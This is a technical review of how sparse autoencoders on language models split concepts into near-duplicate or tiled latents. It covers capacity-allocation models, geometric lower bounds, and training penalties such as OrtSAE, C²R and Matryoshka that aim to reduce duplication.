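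Real latents for months may also be closer together than the table suggests. Researchers see the ring only after subtracting what all the months have in common, and a latent may include that shared part. If the shared part is twice as long as the ring's radius, the cosine between neighboring latents rises from 0.87 to 0.97 for twelve latents on the ring of months, and from 0.62 to 0.92 for seven on the ring of weekdays.

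Each extra latent on a circle reduces the loss only slightly. With $\lambda = 0.1$, going from 12 latents to 24 reduces the loss by about 0.00015 per added latent each time the concept occurs. A latent for a missing concept of strength 1 reduces it by about 0.9 each time that concept occurs. Adding the next latent to the circle is therefore better only if the circle's concept is about 6,000 times as common as the missing one, and differences of that size do occur in text.

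### Dividing latents among concepts

Michaud and colleagues turned this competition into a model of how an SAE's latents are shared out, adapting earlier work by Ari Brill on the scaling of neural networks. Let concept $i$ occur on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the loss on the concept when $n_i$ latents serve it. Training then has to choose the numbers $n_i$ that minimize

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

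where $N$ is the width of the SAE. To write the loss as this sum, the researchers assume that every latent serves a single concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. They acknowledge that absorption and overlapping concepts break these assumptions.

If every concept is a single direction, one latent removes nearly all of a concept's loss and a second adds nothing. The best SAE then has one latent for each of the $N$ most common concepts, and a wider SAE represents more concepts.

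The result can change if extra latents keep helping. Suppose that concept frequencies and losses both follow power laws:

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L_i(n) = n^{-\beta}$$

A larger $\alpha$ means that frequency falls faster from common concepts to rare ones. A larger $\beta$ means that a concept's loss falls faster as it gets more latents, so fewer are worth adding. At the optimum, one more latent must save the same amount wherever it goes, which gives

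$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

| Regime | Number of concepts with a latent | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha < \beta$ | Proportional to $N$ | Proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$ |
| $\beta < \alpha$ | Proportional to $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ | Proportional to $N^{-\beta}$ |

The number of concepts found grows in proportion to the SAE's width when $\alpha < \beta$, but when $\beta < \alpha$, latents accumulate on common concepts. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, an SAE ten times as wide finds only about five times as many concepts, and the most common concept alone gets about a third of all latents.

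A single concept can fill most of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$ in which only the most common concept had a loss that fell gradually with added latents, and every other concept needed exactly one latent. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts, because about 97 million latents went to the most common one.

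The result comes from balancing two gains. The last latent on the common concept saves $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, and a latent for the next missing concept saves $D^{-1.5}$, where $D$ is the number of concepts already found. With $\beta = 0.05$, the two are equal when $n$ is about 97 million and $D$ is about 3 million. The simulated result therefore follows from the assumed curves, and its relevance depends on whether real concepts have such curves.

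### What are α and β in practice?

To estimate $\beta$, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres of various dimensions. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was only about 0.05. For the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss could keep falling until the SAE had at least 10,000 latents.

Their estimates of $\alpha$ are weaker. They ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by firing frequency, which fell with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, and inferred an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own model the exponent for frequency is $1 + \alpha$, so the measured values would make $\alpha$ negative. That would put these SAEs in the regime where discovery keeps pace with width, at least over the measured ranks of 100 to 10,000. The researchers also caution that tiling and absorption could make latent frequencies differ from concept frequencies. A more speculative estimate,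 based on how language models improve with size, gives an $\alpha$ of 0.07 or 0.34, both above 0.05.

The spheres may also be unrealistic, because every point on them has the same strength. In a language model, a text can be strongly or weakly about a month, so activations vary in their distance from the center as well as their position around the ring. When the researchers let the length of the activations vary from 0.5 to 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis, in both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. A circle would then get four latents, with no near-duplicates among them. The researchers consider this probably the strongest argument against the idea that manifolds use up many latents in practice.

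The encoder is a likely reason for this early stop. In the ideal problem, where activations can take any value, one latent can serve every point on a ray from the offset, whatever the strength, so varying the strength shouldn't remove the benefit of tiling. But a ReLU latent fires only when a dot product exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.87, so that at strength 1 the latent fires within 30 degrees of its direction. At strength 2 it fires within 64 degrees, and at strength 0.5 it never fires, so it can't cover the same narrow arc at every strength.

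TopK selection doesn't have this limitation. Doubling an activation doubles its dot product with every encoder vector, so without biases the same latents stay in the top $k$. Bhalla and colleagues saw a related difference when they mapped which latent was most active around the ring of weekdays. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while L1 SAEs divided it along straight boundaries. The plateau in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs may therefore not occur in TopK SAEs.

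Michaud and colleagues leave open which regime real SAEs are in. Their finding that Gemma Scope has few very close live neighbors counts against heavy tiling of rings, but it is weak evidence about concepts with more dimensions. At most 13 directions on a circle can have all pairwise cosines below 0.9. In an eight-dimensional subspace, more than 2,000 can, by the same excluded-directions argument applied earlier to a whole layer. The concepts with the slowest loss curves can therefore take up thousands of latents without producing near-duplicates at that threshold.

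### The least number of directions a concept needs

Dalili and Mahdavi approach the problem from geometry. They consider one concept whose activations have length $t$ and lie in a subspace of $d$ dimensions. An SAE may combine at most $k$ latents to reconstruct each activation, where $k$ is smaller than $d$. If the error must never exceed $\varepsilon$, the number of latents $N$ has to satisfy

$$N \ge C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

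The constant $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and how much of the subspace the concept fills, but not on $\varepsilon$.

The proof uses the fact that $N$ latents form at most $kN^k$ groups of up to $k$ latents. Each group spans a subspace with fewer than $d$ dimensions, so it can accurately reconstruct only a thin band of directions. Each band gets thinner as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and together the bands must cover every direction the concept can take.

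For a circle and one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the required number of latents. The last column of the circle table follows this rule. For a concept that fills eight dimensions, the exponent with one active latent is 7, so halving the error multiplies the required number by 128. With four active latents, the exponent falls to 1. With eight, eight perpendicular directions reconstruct every activation exactly, so no more latents are needed. An SAE with only positive activations could do this with 16 latents, two per dimension.

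The theorem requires the concept to fill a patch of directions in its subspace. A continuous ring meets this condition in its plane, but a curve that winds through eight dimensions does not. The number of latents the curve needs grows only in proportion to $t/\varepsilon$, however many dimensions it passes through. Twelve isolated points, one per month, would need at most twelve latents to be represented without error. The theorem also concerns the worst error on any input, whereas training minimizes the average error, which can stay low despite large errors on rare inputs.

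Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to activations that contain noise and several concepts at once. Here $\varepsilon$ grows to allow for the noise and interference, and $k$ limits the number of latents active on the entire input. $k$ must still be less than the concept's dimension, so for a two-dimensional ring, only one latent could be active on the entire input, far fewer than the dozens or hundreds in ordinary SAEs.

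### Why copies drift apart under an L1 penalty

An L1 penalty favors one mixed latent over two separate ones, as the parent and child example showed. The penalty can therefore make extra directions useful even when an SAE already has enough active latents to reconstruct a concept. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if a dictionary has one latent for each perpendicular axis of the concept's subspace, adding a latent in any other direction within that subspace lowers the average loss.

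Another theorem in the paper applies this to a dictionary that has one latent for each axis and exact copies of those latents in the remaining width. Dalili and Mahdavi keep the original latents fixed and gradually turn one copy toward the diagonal between the axes. Even the smallest turn lowers the average loss, so the duplicated dictionary is not a local minimum.

An L1 penalty neither separates nor merges copies when a concept has only one dimension, as in the earlier case, but it favors separating them when there is a second. On a circle, the path ends with the copy 45 degrees from the original, at a cosine of 0.71. The theorem therefore predicts that, with only one spare latent, an exact duplicate will turn into a clearly different direction. Near-duplicates would return only if many more latents had to share the same plane.

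The proof assumes that the concept has a fixed strength and that all directions in its subspace are equally common. It also uses the best possible activations for each input instead of an encoder's output, and it requires $\lambda < t/\sqrt{d}$ when the loss counts half the squared error. The data contain no other concept for the spare latent to represent. In a real SAE, the gain from turning a copy would compete with the gain from finding a missing concept, as in the capacity-allocation model.

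### Twelve latents or two groups for the months

For Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi compared a published ReLU SAE with their own design, which uses groups of latents that switch on together, so one group can represent a subspace. At each point on the months ring, they identified the active latent or group that contributed most in that point's direction. Twelve latents each contributed most on some part of the ring in the ReLU SAE, compared with two groups in their design. One of those groups contained the complete ring in calendar order.

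The twelve latents were only part of the SAE's response to months. Seventy-seven latents fired on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month name and on fewer than 1% of other tokens, and the twelve supplied 28% of their total activation. In the other design, the two dominant groups supplied 67% of the activity of eight selected groups.

This shows that the SAE spreads its representation of months over many latents, but comparing 12 with 2 exaggerates the difference in directions, because each group contains eight decoder vectors and two groups contain 16. The SAEs also differed in width, L0 and training data. We can't tell from the count whether the twelve latents cover the ring at arbitrary points or stand for the twelve months, and the researchers don't report the cosines between them.

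A broader measurement in the same paper is evidence against very dense tiling. Dalili and Mahdavi linked decoder vectors in the Mistral SAE whose cosine similarity was at least 0.5, kept connected clusters of more than three latents, and counted the dimensions needed to explain 80% of the variation within each cluster. The median cluster had 1.67 latents per dimension. A GPT-2 SAE, clustered by another method, had 2.18. A large family of sibling latents, each with its own perpendicular component, would have about 1.25 by this measure, so there is some redundancy. But the typical cluster is far below the 12 latents per dimension of a ring covered by 24 latents.

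### Does TopK training split concepts too?

The result about duplicates doesn't apply to TopK SAEs, because TopK doesn't penalize the size of activations. The covering theorem applies to any decoder, but only when fewer latents are available for the concept than it has dimensions. A TopK SAE limits the number of active latents across the whole input, so it can use several of them for one concept. Dalili and Mahdavi say their theory doesn't show that TopK training must produce a fragmented dictionary.

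Their experiment with artificial data shows when a concept with several dimensions might fill a dictionary with similar directions. Each activation combined four of 256 concepts, each with 1 to 16 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and counted how many latents supplied 90% of the reconstruction in each concept's subspace.

| Dimensions of the concept | Latents at an L0 of 64 | Latents at an L0 of 32 |
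|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 |

At an L0 of 64, every concept used about two latents per dimension, the same number at which the loss stopped falling in the experiments with varying strength. At an L0 of 32, the largest concepts no longer followed this pattern, and the SAE explained only 47% of their variance, compared with 93% at an L0 of 64. Since the dictionary had only 4,096 latents in total, several concepts probably shared many of the 647. A shortage of active latents can therefore spread a high-dimensional concept over much of the dictionary. Such a shortage would rarely affect a two-dimensional ring at the L0 values researchers use.

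Bhalla and colleagues found that too large an L0 also causes problems. They trained TopK SAEs on mixtures of circles, spheres, spirals and other known shapes. A compact set of latents represented each shape best when $k$ was about 4. With a smaller $k$, unrelated latents represented different parts of a shape. With a larger $k$, many redundant latents fired on each point, which the researchers call dilution.

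Their SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which included TopK and four other types, resembled the diluted case. Each shape needed many more latents than it had dimensions, and many of these latents were active over limited, overlapping ranges. But some were not arbitrary slices. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on a particular final digit and others that carried information about the decade. A reader could name both kinds, and a latent for years ending in 7 covers many separate points on the curve.

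Bhalla and colleagues took the three main latents for each of colors, weekdays and temperature and tested which measures grouped them by concept. Decoder cosine failed, while measures based on whether latents tend to fire together or separately worked well. Nine latents are a small sample, but the result fits the geometry. Seven latents spaced evenly around a ring have a cosine of only 0.62 between neighbors, so a search for near-duplicates would miss tiling this coarse.

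### Width and the shape of a layer's activations

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of width on a larger scale in *The Geometric Wall*, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they estimated how fast the reconstruction error falls as width increases at an L0 of 50, then compared this rate with the overall shape of the layer's activations. In the 9B model, a measure of curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the rate between layers, and it predicted the rate almost as well for layers left out of the fit.

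Curvature and dimension vary together in language models, so the researchers also trained TopK SAEs on 150 artificial shapes in which the two varied separately. For shapes with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature for 9%. Curvature better predicted the error that remained at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly. This agrees with the geometry of the covering theorem, because the 32 active latents outnumbered the dimensions of every flat shape.

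These findings bear on the two regimes in the capacity-allocation model, where the total loss falls at a rate set by the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the rate depends on the shape of the activations, $\beta$ may be the smaller, and latents would then accumulate on common concepts. But the shape of a whole layer isn't the shape of one concept, and concept frequencies may also change from layer to layer. Zaher and colleagues think curvature affects the measured rate in Gemma mostly by leaving an error that extra width removes only slowly. The wider SAEs also had different training budgets.

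A more direct test would count the latents that represent a known ring, such as the months, in SAEs of increasing width at a fixed L0. If the count levels off near four, the extra latents are representing other concepts. If it keeps growing, the wider SAEs are using latents for the ring that could have represented something new.

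## What do near-duplicates cost, and can training prevent them?

A near-duplicate may take up a latent that could have represented a rarer concept, inflate a count of concepts, or leave a concept in place after a researcher has tried to remove it. Researchers have mostly argued that these problems occur, without measuring them. Several training methods make decoder directions much less similar, in some cases about as dissimilar as random ones, but lower similarity doesn't show that a method removed duplicates and kept real sub-concepts.

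### Lost capacity and inflated counts

Jin and colleagues argue that splitting wastes capacity that could be used for new concepts on variations of known ones. A forum post, *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, similarly argues that latents for common combinations may leave less common concepts without a latent. Jin and colleagues don't measure how many concepts an SAE misses for this reason.

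The loss from strict copies is probably small. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, a concept had an even chance of getting a latent if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. Suppose 10% of latents are surplus copies, the highest estimate for Switch SAEs. A dictionary with 12 million live latents would then have 10.8 million distinct ones, and the frequency needed for an even chance would rise from about one occurrence in 12 million words to about one in 10.8 million. Most other designs have far fewer copies.

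If copies wasted much capacity, an SAE trained to avoid them should reconstruct activations better at the same width and L0. The two main penalties described below reduced the average nearest-neighbor cosine by about 70%, yet reconstruction hardly changed. This result isn't decisive, because a penalty can also make reconstruction worse and hide a gain from removing copies. Both penalties were also added to BatchTopK SAEs, which had almost no near-duplicates in Choi and colleagues' counts, so there may have been little capacity to recover.

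Duplicates also inflate counts. If 1.5% of 65,536 latents are duplicates and they come in pairs, counting latents overstates the number of distinct directions by about 490. Nobody seems to have measured this inflation directly. Tiling could distort a count far more, since dozens of latents may respond to one concept, as 77 did to month names in the Mistral-7B SAE.

Dalili and Mahdavi point out that dividing a concept among many latents may also require more training data. Suppose 12 latents divide a concept evenly, and each learns only from the inputs on which it fires. On average, the concept has to occur about 37 times before every latent has seen at least one example. But if the concept is a ring in a plane, two different noise-free points are enough to determine the plane. They derive general bounds for both cases, but the bound for separate latents assumes a fixed dictionary, so it doesn't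 show how much extra data a real SAE needs.

### Interventions that leave a copy in place

Suppose latents A and B are copies whose decoder directions have a cosine of 0.95. If A's activation is 3 and B's is 2 on some input, together they contribute $3 + 0.95 \times 2 = 4.9$ along A's direction. A researcher who sets A to zero leaves 1.9, or 39% of the concept. If only one copy is active on each input, setting A to zero removes the concept where A is active but leaves all of it where B is active. In either case, the researcher may underestimate how much the language model depends on the concept. Adding a concept is less of a problem, because either copy's decoder direction works.

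No published experiment seems to compare removing one near-duplicate with removing the whole group. The closest evidence is from *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026), which studies overlap between decoder directions in general. Adding $\alpha$ times one decoder direction to an activation changes the activation's dot product with any other decoder direction by $\alpha$ times the cosine between the two directions. With $\alpha = 200$, the value used in the paper's experiments, the dot product changes by 180 for a direction at a cosine of 0.9 and by 20 for one at 0.1.

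Miller and colleagues further trained a published TopK SAE with 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, adding a penalty on decoder similarity. They then inserted the SAE into the language model, so that everything passed through it, and fine-tuned the model on mathematical word problems while keeping the decoder fixed. They did this with three penalty strengths and once without a penalty.

In each version, they found 12 latents for male first names. While the model solved a problem about a man with one of these names, they switched off that name's latent and switched on another's. Across 3,960 combinations, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strictest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly.

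Other measures improved less. The share of the original answer that survived the intervention was 0.773 with the strictest penalty, 0.763 without one, and below 0.763 at both milder settings. The researchers also fine-tuned the language model separately around each SAE, so part of the improvement may come from changes in the model. The experiment supports the claim that overlap interferes with interventions, but it doesn't measure the harm done by near-duplicates, because the researchers didn't select the name latents for being near-duplicates.

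### Penalties on decoder similarity

The most direct remedy is to add decoder similarity to the loss. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, do this with a BatchTopK SAE. Their penalty is

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(\max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

where $M$ is the width. Each latent pays for the similarity of its nearest neighbor only, and squaring makes close pairs much more expensive than distant ones. Comparing all two billion pairs in a dictionary of 65,536 would be slow, so at every step the researchers shuffle the latents into eight groups and look for neighbors only within a group. Two copies land in the same group about once in eight steps. With more groups and a penalty applied only every fifth step, training took 4% longer than for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

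On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 70, the average nearest-neighbor cosine fell from 0.354 to 0.112. The formula for random directions gives about 0.10 at this width. Explained variance fell only slightly, from 0.843 to 0.836. The absorption rate fell from 0.220 to 0.095. On layer 12, absorption was 65% lower than in the BatchTopK SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues also report that OrtSAE finds 9% more distinct features. This figure is the share of OrtSAE latents that had no counterpart in a BatchTopK SAE with a cosine of at least 0.2. In the other direction, 1.5% of the BatchTopK latents had no counterpart in the OrtSAE. Some of the unmatched OrtSAE latents may represent concepts that the BatchTopK SAE missed. But a penalty that pushes directions apart can also push them away from the concepts they represented, and those latents would count as distinct too.

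Miller and colleagues' penalty adds up the squared dot products of all pairs in a random sample of 1,024 latents. They justify it with a classical theorem on when a sparse reconstruction is unique. If $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary, no activation has two different exact reconstructions with at most $K$ latents as long as

$$K < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

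With even one pair at 0.9, this guarantee covers only reconstructions that use one latent. It would cover the 20 active latents in their SAEs only if $\mu$ were below 0.026. The Welch bound for 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions is 0.020, so only an almost perfect arrangement could meet that limit, and no arrangement could meet the stricter limit for more than 24 active latents. The theorem gives a reason to prefer less similar directions, but it can't guarantee unique reconstructions at the L0 values in common use.

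### Penalizing latents that take turns

L1 and L0 penalties look at one input at a time, so they can't detect copies that fire on different inputs. Jin and colleagues' method, C²R, adds a term computed over a whole batch. Let $z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activations on the batch, $n(i)$ its nearest neighbor by decoder direction, and $\rho_i$ their cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative. The extra loss is

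$$L_{\text{C²R}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\rho_i^2\,\big(\lVert z_i\rVert + \lVert z_{n(i)}\rVert\big)$$

Suppose a concept occurs on 100 inputs in a batch, always with strength 1. If one latent fires on all of them and its copy stays off, the two lengths are 10 and 0, for a total of 10. If each copy fires on 50 inputs, the lengths are $\sqrt{50}$ each, for a total of 14.1. L1 and L0 are the same in both cases, but the new term is 41% higher when the copies split the inputs. If both copies fire on every input at half strength, the total is 10 again, so this part of the loss does not penalize them. The weight $\rho_i^2$ still pushes their directions apart, and the limit on L0 already discourages them from firing together.

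The term also reduces absorption but does not always push it to zero. In Jin and colleagues' model with one parent latent and one child latent, let $A$ be the parent's total squared strength on inputs without the child, and $B$ the total squared strength of what is specific to the child. Before weighting by the cosine, the term is lowest when the child latent takes over a share of the parent's strength equal to

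$$s = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{A/B}}$$

The median $A/B$ in their SAEs was about 82, so the penalty would leave roughly 10% of the parent with the child latent. The penalty opposes absorption when the share is above that level and encourages it otherwise. The researchers found that 88.1% of absorption pairs were in the range where the penalty opposes absorption.

The table compares C²R with three other designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The first three columns of numbers are averages over five seeds, with 95% confidence intervals where available. The KL score measures how closely the language model's predictions match its original ones when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and 1 is a perfect score. The last two columns score interventions that switch off latents, and higher is better. One tests whether this removes misleading associations, such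 as gender in a classifier for professions. The other tests whether switching off latents for one class affects only that class.

| SAE | Nearest-neighbor cosine | Absorption rate | KL score | Removing associations | Targeting one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.9621 ± 0.0006 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.9597 ± 0.0008 | 0.117 | 0.037 |
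| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.9615 ± 0.0006 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| C²R | 0.099 | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.9628 ± 0.0004 | 0.105 | 0.023 |

C²R and OrtSAE both reduced absorption substantially, but their intervals overlap, so these runs don't show that C²R is better. Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest absorption and the best scores on both intervention tests, even though their decoder directions were more similar to one another than those of the two penalized SAEs. In this small comparison, the intervention scores follow absorption more closely than they follow decoder similarity, so lower similarity may not be the main reason that interventions improve.

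Jin and colleagues also count how many latents a classifier needs for each first letter. This splitting score was 1.096 for BatchTopK and 1.039 for C²R, again with overlapping intervals. If the score is an average over 26 letters, BatchTopK needed two or three extra latents in total and C²R needed one. Even the baseline rarely split these concepts, so the test has little room to show an improvement.

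The cosine column also needs some caution, because both penalties minimize nearly the same quantity that it measures. As an alternative measure, Korznikov and colleagues used a meta-SAE, which explained 34% of the variance in OrtSAE's decoder directions and 49% in BatchTopK's. But nearly perpendicular directions share little structure that a meta-SAE could use, so this result also follows largely from the penalty.

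### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, reconstruct each activation several times, once with a small set of latents and again with larger sets that include the small one. The loss includes the error of each reconstruction, so each set has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. In Jin and colleagues' runs, the smallest set had 1/32 of the latents, or 2,048, and the next three had 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2.

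Suppose the smallest set contains a mathematics latent, and an algebra latent appears only in a larger set. If absorption kept the mathematics latent off on algebra text, the smallest reconstruction would have a large error, because it has no algebra latent. This explains why Matryoshka SAEs have low absorption rates. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues measured a rate of 0.015 for a Matryoshka SAE, compared with 0.095 for OrtSAE.

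Nesting doesn't directly prevent copies, because two latents that enter the dictionary in the same set can still have the same direction and activate on different inputs. The design also reconstructs somewhat less accurately than BatchTopK, with an explained variance of 0.811 compared with 0.843 in the same experiment. A small inner set may also mix correlated concepts, as other narrow SAEs do. Korznikov and colleagues write that training takes 50% longer, but their timings show 15%.

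The two groups that reported these Matryoshka results were proposing other methods, yet both found that Matryoshka reduced absorption most, which makes that result fairly credible.

### Groups of latents and several experts

SASA is the design by Dalili and Mahdavi whose groups of latents represented the months in Mistral-7B. It limits the number of active groups instead of active latents, so a group counts once toward the limit however many of its directions it uses. A penalty on the sum of the singular values of each group's decoder discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need.

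The researchers prove that one group recovering the whole subspace minimizes this objective when the data contain a single such concept. In experiments on GPT-2 with matched budgets, SASA had lower absorption for families of concepts and predicted their members better from a few values, but reconstructed activations less accurately. SASA makes the family the unit of interpretation without identifying which of its latents are redundant, which suits tiled concepts well. For distinct siblings, interpreting the group also requires describing what different positions inside it mean.

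Scale SAE, a 2025 design, addresses the duplication between experts in Switch SAEs by activating several experts on each input. The SAE can then send mathematical text to one mathematics expert and still use others for the rest of the content. If two active experts held copies of the same feature, the copies would also fire together, which a limit on L0 discourages. The benefit depends on whether the part of the SAE that chooses experts learns to consistently send a concept to the same expert.

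### Does a finer latent save bits?

MDL-SAEs (minimum description length SAEs), proposed in 2024, use the width that gives the shortest description of the activations. A description must identify the active latents, give their strengths, and be accurate enough to reconstruct the activation. An efficient code uses about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for an event with probability $p$, so common latents have shorter codes.

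Unlike L1 and L0, description length penalizes copies that take turns firing. If a mathematics latent fires on 1% of inputs, naming it takes 6.6 bits. If two copies replace it and one of them, chosen at random, fires each time, each copy fires half as often and takes 7.6 bits to name. The extra bit identifies which copy fired but adds no information about the activation.

If the two latents represent algebra and geometry, using the extra bit makes the reconstruction more accurate. In the example where each sub-concept adds a component of length 0.3, one shared latent leaves a squared error of 0.045 on every mathematical input, while two separate latents leave none. Whether the split is worthwhile depends on the accuracy required. The same applies to a tiled concept, where each doubling of the number of latents requires one more bit and reduces the error by less than the previous doubling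 did.

This kind of code also implies that a conjunction should have its own latent when its parts occur together more often than they would by chance, by enough for the saved bits to outweigh the extra dictionary entry. Suppose "red" and "square" each occur on 1% of inputs. Naming both takes 13.3 bits. If they are independent, they occur together on 0.01% of inputs, so a name for "red square" also takes 13.3 bits and saves nothing. If they occur together on 0.5% of inputs, the combined name takes only 7.6 bits. This calculation leaves out the bits for strengths, which would somewhat favor the combined latent.

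Description length is a more principled criterion than cosine similarity because it accounts for both what a second latent adds and how often. But a shorter description of the activations doesn't prove that the language model uses the same units as the dictionary.

A proposal from April 2026 trains an SAE jointly with a meta-SAE. If the loss rewards decoder directions that the meta-SAE can't build from shared parts, it would discourage composites as well as copies. Like a cosine penalty, such a loss would also penalize real sub-concepts such as algebra and geometry, because their directions are mostly shared.

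### Can a similarity penalty tell a copy from a sub-concept?

OrtSAE's penalty uses only the decoder, so it treats two copies with a cosine of 0.92 the same as two real sub-concepts with a cosine of 0.92. C²R also uses activations, but algebra and geometry latents fire on different inputs, just as copies do. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, C²R's term is the same whether the two groups of 50 are random or are algebra and geometry.

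Training can respond to the penalty in several ways, so the penalty doesn't necessarily destroy the sub-concepts. The table uses the same siblings as before, each with the shared component of length 1 and its own component of length 0.3.

| Response to the penalty | Active latents per input | Squared error | Distinction between siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both latents as they are | 1 | 0 | Kept |
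| Use one latent for the shared part and one for each sibling's own part | 2 | 0 | Kept |
| Merge the two latents | 1 | 0.045 | Lost |
| Turn them apart until their cosine is 0.5 | 1 | 0.107 | Kept, with inaccurate directions |

Supporters of these penalties hope for the second response, and Korznikov and colleagues show examples in which it seems to happen. In one, a BatchTopK latent that fires only on the token "Queen" is close to a sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for the same token and one for royal titles in general. The researchers selected these examples for accurate decomposition (cosine above 0.95), so the examples show that separation can happen but not how often.

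Separating the latent helps if it originally combined several concepts. But if the language model has a single fine-grained concept for algebra, the penalty has split it into parts that the model doesn't use separately. In both cases the information is preserved, but representing it takes another active latent, which at a fixed L0 leaves fewer for other information.

Merging is more worrying because it can be hard to detect from average reconstruction error. In the example, it adds an error of only 4% of the activation's squared length, and does so only on mathematical text. The risk is highest for rare sub-concepts. If a pair of siblings becomes 100 times rarer, the reconstruction benefit of keeping both falls by a factor of 100, but OrtSAE's penalty on them stays the same. C²R's penalty falls by a factor of about 10, because the length of a list of activations grows with the square root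 of the number of entries. Relative to the benefit of keeping both siblings, the penalty therefore becomes 100 times larger under OrtSAE and about 10 times larger under C²R.

Jin and colleagues give a similar reason for scaling their penalty by activation. They found that 0.9% of latents were dead with their method, C²R, compared with 4.6% with OrtSAE and 0.06% with BatchTopK. The lower share with C²R than with OrtSAE fits the idea that a uniform penalty harms rare latents, but dead latents can have other causes.

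Jin and colleagues also removed the cosine weight, so that the penalty applied to neighbors regardless of similarity. The KL score fell from 0.963 to 0.844 with this change, and to 0.944 when they instead applied the penalty to all pairs rather than nearest neighbors. These ablations show that the method has to be selective, but they don't test whether it is selective enough to spare siblings. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R "may suppress legitimate polysemanticity" when distinct concepts have moderately similar directions, and say that this needs further study.

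General benchmarks are only weak evidence that the penalty preserves fine distinctions. OrtSAE latents were about as easy to explain as BatchTopK latents, and small sets of them detected concepts such as sentiment about equally well. But a merged mathematics latent would also be easy to explain, and detecting sentiment doesn't require separating closely related concepts. A more relevant test would take pairs of latents from an ordinary SAE that pass the checks in the second section, including the one for an effect on the model's predictions, and measure whether a classifier can still tell apart the passages that activate each latent using the penalized SAE's reconstructions.

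Other designs restrict the penalty. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which introduced MP-SAE, argues for reducing overlap between levels of a hierarchy while tolerating it within a level. The direction for mathematics would then be perpendicular to the direction for what is specific to algebra, but the directions for algebra and geometry could remain similar. This tolerance has a drawback, since MP-SAE had a large and growing share of duplicated latents in Choi and colleagues' comparison.

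*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) proposes a penalty that could in principle treat copies and siblings differently. It pushes the encoder vector of one latent to be perpendicular to the decoder vector of another, and applies only to the top level of a two-level dictionary. Its stated purpose is to discourage several latents for one concept, such as "dog". Two latents with the same decoder direction can't satisfy it, because an encoder perpendicular to the other's decoder would also be perpendicular to its own. Siblings at a cosine of 0.92 can satisfy it if each encoder turns about 67 degrees away from its own decoder. The encoder then has to be 2.5 times as long to give the same activation, which magnifies interference by up to the same factor. At a cosine of 0.99, the factor is about seven. The penalty therefore distinguishes copies from siblings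 best when the siblings aren't very similar. The paper reports that the penalty greatly reduced the number of unused latents.

### Working with an existing dictionary

Most people who use an SAE didn't train it and can't change its loss, but they can still treat similar latents as a group. Dalili and Mahdavi say interpreting a split concept requires looking at the whole cluster of near-duplicate latents. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun et al., 2026) proposes LocA-SAE, a method that groups close latents by how much their angles vary.

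A user can list all live latents whose decoder cosine with the latent of interest is above 0.7, then repeat the search at 0.9 to see how much the list depends on the threshold. All latents in a group should be similar to each other, as in complete-linkage clustering. If the concept might vary continuously, the user can also check which latents tend to fire together or alternate, because neighbors in a coarse tiling can have a cosine below 0.7.

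The group can then serve as one detector. Its value on an input is the length of its combined contribution,

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i \in G} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert$$

where $G$ is the group. This works whether the latents fire together or take turns, and it fills gaps such as the missed "al-" examples in the Arabic-script latent. The individual activations should stay available, since they may still separate sub-concepts.

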